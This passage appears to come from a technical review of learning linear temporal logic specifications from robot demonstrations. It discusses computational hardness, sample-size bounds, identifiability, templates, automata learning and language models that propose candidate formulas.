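The method provably returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, assuming its planner always finds a better path if one exists. The planner used for complicated robots does not guarantee this, and if it misses a path, the method may stop at a formula that is too weak.

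### Adding a description in words

A person who demonstrates a task can usually also describe it, and the description can narrow the search in ways that a few examples cannot, for instance by indicating which facts matter. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar combined examples with natural language in a 2020 paper on interactive synthesis of specifications. According to Ghiorzi and colleagues, that paper builds on the same SAT-based method as the work of Chou and colleagues.

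Language models have since made it possible to specify tasks without demonstrations. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, reports growing interest in translating instructions into temporal logic, including work on guaranteeing that the translation is correct. For learning LTL formulas from demonstrations, the survey still cites the 2018 study by Shah and colleagues and a 2022 article by Chou and colleagues.

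### Long tasks by people

The table gives the largest formula from each main experiment, counted in syntax-tree nodes with the added operators written out.

| Task | Traces | Who or what produced them | Limits on the search | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling | good and bad, number not stated | a program | required propositions | 9 (incorrect) | 73 s |
| Delivery before the battery runs out | good and bad, number not stated | a simulated robot | none, but people disabled two propositions | 9 | 32 s |
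| Setting a table | 71 good | six people | clauses from a template | 63 | not stated |
| Recharging only when dry | 5 unlabelled | a human operator, in the paper's scenario | 930 candidates | 10 | 95 s |
| Serving a drink | 2 good | human demonstration in virtual reality | near-optimal behaviour, added operators | 18 | 90 min |
| Fetching coffee | 2 good | a simulated robot | near-optimal behaviour, added operators | 20 | not stated |

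The 63-node formula is by far the largest, but its template also restricted the learner the most. The template has no "or" between subtasks, so it cannot express that either the glass or the mug will do. Its ordering clauses cover only the first time each piece is in place, so they cannot express a rule such as "whenever someone moves the bowl, put it back". A household task with choices or repetitions would need a different template, and someone would have to know this before learning started.

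The delivery study restricted its search the least and kept to formulas with fewer than ten nodes. Its traces came from a robot that followed a program, so they are probably more uniform than a person's would be. Roy and Huang's tests also used a program as the teacher.

None of these studies searches all LTL formulas for the rule behind human demonstrations of a task with dozens of dependent steps. The tasks people demonstrated involved eight pieces of tableware or three places for an arm to visit, and the researchers supplied the relevant propositions. The studies don't use Scarlet, Bolt or the GPU learner, so it is unknown how well the fastest current programs would do on recordings of people. Testing these programs on the 71 table-setting demonstrations would require negative examples, which Shah and colleagues didn't collect for that task.

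## Whether hardness limits the inference of long tasks

The demonstration studies kept to short tasks or narrow templates, and the hardness proofs seem to explain why. The argument goes like this:

1. The tasks people want robots to learn are long.
2. Long tasks need large formulas.
3. Finding a minimal formula is NP-hard.
4. So robots cannot infer such tasks from demonstrations.

If P ≠ NP, this rules out a learner that knows nothing about the task in advance, accepts any sample and always finds a minimal formula quickly. It rules out little else, because the second step is false for many tasks and the third concerns the worst possible samples, which may differ greatly from recordings of people.

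### Long tasks and large formulas

The horizon of a task, the number of time steps it takes, can grow while the formula stays the same. "Always keep the door shut" is G d, of size 2, whether the robot works for a minute or a year. Checking the formula on a longer trace takes little extra computation. *LogicGuard* (2025) applies LTL rules to a long task, mining a diamond in Minecraft. A language model proposes actions, and an automaton checks each one against the rules, which need not get longer as the game goes on.

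Other tasks need larger formulas. Suppose clearing up after dinner has ten subgoals in a fixed order, a₁ to a₁₀. The nested chain F(a₁ ∧ F(a₂ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀)) expresses this task and has size 3 · 10 − 1 = 29. With ten letters and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, there are about 10^29 formulas up to that size. Bolt stops enumerating at size 8, and the GPU learner, which built about 680 million formulas a second in one example, would need trillions of years at that speed to go through them all.

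Most of those 10^29 formulas are irrelevant if the learner knows what kind of task to expect. The ten subgoals have only 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, few enough for a laptop to test. A good run can narrow the search further. If each of the ten events occurs once in the run and formulas may use only F and ∧, the learner just has to decide which events to include in the chain, so about a thousand candidates remain.

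The search becomes difficult when the log records many events unrelated to the task. If only ten of the 200 events in a run are part of the task, there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten events. An unfiltered log can therefore be a bigger obstacle than a long task. The demonstration studies mostly avoided this problem because the researchers chose the propositions.

### Which bad runs make a sample hard

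The problem remains hard in the worst case even with only one demonstration, since the reduction for F and ∧ uses a single positive trace. The difficulty comes from negative traces that each leave out several events, any of which could explain the failure.

If each bad run has only one fault, there is nothing to choose. For the ten subgoals, the following 20 runs are enough, provided that each begins with a neutral starting event:

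- one good run
- ten bad runs that each leave out a different subgoal
- nine bad runs that each swap two neighbouring subgoals.

The chain of size 29 is then the smallest separating formula built from F and ∧, and any other such formula of that size is equivalent to it. The swaps are necessary because F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀, which requires all ten propositions to occur but in any order, also has 29 nodes.

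It is an empirical question whether people's failed attempts resemble these helpful runs or the runs in the hardness proofs. A clumsy attempt can easily have several faults, but none of the demonstration studies measured how often this happens or whether the faults overlap in a way that makes the search hard.

Skilled demonstrators create a different problem, because their traces can lack the incomplete and dead-end runs that a learner needs to work out the intermediate stages of a task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes this problem for reward machines, which are automata that specify when a learning agent receives a reward. When an agent already follows a good policy, its traces concentrate on near-optimal paths. The paper proposes adding artificial traces generated from an earlier version of the machine.

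Samples without informative failures are often easy to separate, but the resulting formula may be wrong. If the robot never reaches the last subgoal in any of the bad runs, F a₁₀ separates the sample. A learner finds this formula immediately, but it leaves out the first nine subgoals.

### How many labelled runs are enough

How much data a learner needs is a separate question from how long it must compute. Under certain assumptions, a standard result gives a number of runs that always suffices.

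Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of formulas. If a formula misclassifies more than a fraction ε of all runs, the probability that it correctly classifies m independent runs is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The probability that H contains any such formula that fits all m runs is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is at most δ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

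With that many runs, any formula in H that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten letters, Mascle and colleagues' bound on the number of formulas up to size 29 is 60^29. The table uses ε = δ = 0.05, so the learned formula may misclassify up to 5% of new runs, and the guarantee may fail up to 5% of the time.

| What the learner considers | Number of formulas | Sufficient labelled runs |
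|---|---|---|
| All formulas up to size 29, using the bound | 4 × 10^51 | 2,400 |
| All formulas up to size 29, using the accurate count | 10^29 | 1,400 |
| All formulas up to size 58, using the bound | 10^103 | 4,800 |
| The ten subgoals in some order | 3.6 million | 360 |

The number of runs required grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas, whereas a naive search may have to test every formula. A learner could therefore have enough data for a task of size 29 and still have no feasible way to find the formula.

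The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the runs on which the formula will be used.
- The labels are correct.
- H is fixed in advance and contains a formula that fits.
- The learner finds such a formula, which is the NP-hard part.

A formula with a small average error can also make an important mistake. If a pan catches fire in one run out of a thousand, a formula that ignores fires can easily meet the 5% limit.

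Tolerating a small error doesn't remove the hardness in general. If traces are drawn uniformly at random from a hard sample of 1,000 and the error must be below 1/1,000, the learner has to classify every trace in the sample correctly. A learner that could always do this quickly with a formula of size at most k, whenever one exists, would give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

### Whether the formula has to be minimal

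That last argument depends on the size limit k. A robot may not need the smallest formula, and the intended formula may not be the smallest one that fits. In the original cup example, X X s was as small as c U s but had the wrong meaning.

A formula of twice the minimal size is nearly as useful as a minimal one for predicting which new runs are good. The table shows that allowing size 58 instead of 29 only doubles the sufficient number of runs. Even an algorithm that only matched the logarithmic barrier to approximation would be good enough for prediction. Its formulas would always be within a factor of ln(n) of the minimal size, where n is the number of negative traces, and about 24,000 runs would suffice for the ten-subgoal task. However, nobody knows of a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this ratio for F and ∧.

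Some limit on size is still necessary. A formula that lists every good run grows with the sample, so the bound doesn't apply to it. A person reading the formula may also need it to be much smaller than a robot does.

A SAT-based learner that does not require a minimal formula can skip proving that no smaller one exists, but it still has to find a reasonably small formula, which can also be hard.

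### What examples can pin down

A low error rate is a weaker goal than identifying the intended rule. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* examines when a finite sample can identify a rule completely. For finite traces with at least two propositions, this is possible only in a few small fragments of LTL. It is impossible in every fragment that contains "until" and in every fragment that combines a temporal operator with all the ordinary logical connectives.

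It also fails for F and ∧. Suppose the intended rule is F(p ∧ q), "at some step, the robot holds the cup while the tap is running". Rival formulas can require p, then q, then p again, and so on for any number of alternations, with each at the same step as the previous one or later. A run where p and q hold at the same step satisfies every such rival. A run where they never hold together violates any rival with more alternations than the run has steps. So whenever F(p ∧ q) fits a finite sample, a long enough rival fits it too.

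The result is more favourable for tasks in which each subgoal must come strictly after the previous one. A finite set of examples can uniquely identify each formula built from X, ∧ and a "strictly later" operator, but the total size of the examples can grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's size.

A limit on formula size also removes the problem, since a finite sample can exclude every rival up to that size. A preference for small formulas has a similar effect. When a learner tries formulas in a fixed order, such as by size, every LTL formula on finite traces has a sample from which the learner returns the right formula, and adding more correct examples doesn't change the answer. Minimality can therefore help a learner identify a rule as well as make the result readable. But the sample has to be well chosen, and a few ordinary demonstrations may not be nearly enough.

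The paper also proposes patterns that stand for many traces at once. Two of them pin down F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q:

- Good: any steps, then a step with both p and q, then any steps.
- Bad: any number of steps, none with both p and q.

Someone teaching a robot could more easily describe these patterns in words than act out hundreds of runs. Similar patterns work for every formula built from ∧, ∨ and "strictly later", but the general construction gives only a doubly exponential bound on their total size.

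### Restricting or splitting the task

Restricting the form of the formula reduces both the search and the amount of data needed, as it did for the ten ordered subgoals. It can also make the result more useful. The program by Kouteili and colleagues used a template of assumptions and guarantees, and for every specification it learned this way, some controller could provide the guarantees whenever the assumptions held. Of the formulas that ATLAS found without the template, 24% could not be enforced by any controller. But someone has to choose a suitable template in advance, as with table setting.

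Splitting a task into parts can help even more. If a person marks where each of the ten subgoals begins and ends, the learner could solve ten small problems, each with a formula such as F a₁, which has size 2. But a rule that spans several parts, such as keeping the cup upright from grasp to delivery, may not be visible in any single part.

*STeP* (2026) handles such lasting rules by using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to translate an instruction into one formula of signal temporal logic. The system then splits the formula into ordered subtasks such as "open", "pick" and "place". Each subtask has its own goal and keeps all the lasting constraints, and the robot moves on when it reaches the goal. Splitting the formula makes a long task easier to carry out, but *STeP* doesn't address how to infer the formula from demonstrations.

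### Asking for labels

A learner that chooses which runs to ask about can need far fewer labels. If every answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 97 answers would be enough to identify one of the 10^29 formulas up to size 29, but real questions rarely divide the candidates so evenly. In general, Roy and Huang prove only that, after the initial sample, the learner asks fewer questions than there are candidates with different meanings. In their experiments the learner did much better, needing about 16 labels on average for targets of size 2 to 7 when any sequence of facts could be a trace.

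Asking questions reduces the number of labels the learner needs, but the learner still has to represent all the candidate formulas. In one run with a maximum size of 9 and three propositions, the program generated 31.4 million formulas. Extending this method to size 29 would require a different way to search.

Roy and Huang also let the teacher give hints, for example that events happen in the wrong order. When the learner first searched only formulas of the kind suggested by a correct hint, it needed 10 to 16% fewer labels and generated about a fifth fewer candidates. Wrong hints reduced the number of successful runs from all 100 to 74 with unrestricted traces, and from all 80 to 43 in the simulated worlds. They did no harm if the learner used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first. The teacher was a program, so these figures don't show how often people would give wrong hints.

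### Learning automata instead

An automaton for the ten subgoals in a fixed order needs only 11 states, because it only tracks how many subgoals the robot has reached. If the robot can reach them in any order, the automaton has to track which ones it has reached, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. The formula has 29 nodes in both cases. Automata therefore suit some long tasks but are very inefficient for others. Finding the smallest automaton from a fixed sample is also NP-hard.

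Two recent methods use automata to address unfiltered logs. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses a SAT encoding to learn both a reward machine and the propositions that drive it. *LATMOS* (2025) also learns an automaton from sequences of observations, and criticizes existing logical and automaton models for relying on handcrafted propositions and task states. Learning the propositions makes the methods more widely applicable, but the learner must infer more from the same data.

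Automata are much easier to learn when the learner can ask questions. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, takes polynomial time if a teacher can label individual runs and check whether a proposed automaton is correct, giving a counterexample if it isn't. Most people could label runs but couldn't check an automaton. *L*LM* (2024) combines demonstrations and labelled examples with a language model that is given a description of the task. The model answers simple questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the resulting automaton always fits the labelled examples. Both the description and the option to answer "unsure" improved the results.

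### Language models that propose formulas

Checking a formula is fast, so a learner can take candidates from any source, including a language model. Evaluating a formula with 29 nodes on 2,400 traces of 100 steps takes about seven million elementary operations, well under a second on an ordinary computer. The check proves that the formula separates the sample, but not that it is minimal.

A good proposal can also reduce the data needed. If the model writes one formula from a verbal description before anyone draws the test runs, H contains only that formula. With ε = δ = 0.05, 60 correctly classified runs are then enough, instead of 2,400. For 100 proposals, about 150 would be enough. Roy and Huang use the single-formula bound to test their learner's final answer. The description replaces most of the labelled examples if it leads the model to a suitable formula.

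*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) presents Janaka, a tool that gives ChatGPT 4.0 some good traces and an explanation in English, then scores the formulas ChatGPT proposes on the traces. If none scores well enough, Janaka replaces random parts of the best ones with blanks and uses a constraint solver to fill them in.

In one example, a web designer explained that a user who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. The language model wrongly began its formula with "eventually". Janaka changed this to "always", which fitted the logs better, but the new formula no longer required the session ever to end. Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies.

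People can also help choose among the proposals. Mendoza et al. (2026) generate candidate formulas from written requirements and ask users to accept or reject traces on which the candidates disagree. Earlier methods could require users to inspect about one trace per candidate, while the new tool reduced manual validation by a factor of up to 10.83.

The closest recent test of proposing rules from labelled examples alone used regular expressions, which describe sets of strings. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, compared two ways of using a language model to propose these expressions. In one, the model saw randomly chosen labelled strings. In the other, a program compared each proposal with the correct expression and returned strings on which they differed, and the model revised its proposal.

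On the hardest group of simple expressions, with four levels of nested repetition, the counterexamples and revisions raised the success rate from 3.2% to 38.1%. On the hardest group in a richer language, it rose from 38.9% to 74.1%. Generating ten proposals in each round of revision did no better than generating one per counterexample round. Better feedback did help, especially patterns that each stood for many counterexamples, like the patterns used to identify F(p ∧ q).

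The choice of model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the hardest simple expressions, while the smaller open model gpt-oss-120b solved 38.1%. GPT-5.4 also solved 75% of expressions with three levels of nesting from random labelled strings alone. Newer models may do better.

These success rates depend partly on a teacher that knows the correct expression and can find every kind of mistake, which someone training a household robot could not do. The targets were also fairly small. Their automata had three to nine states, and ten subgoals in a fixed order need 11.
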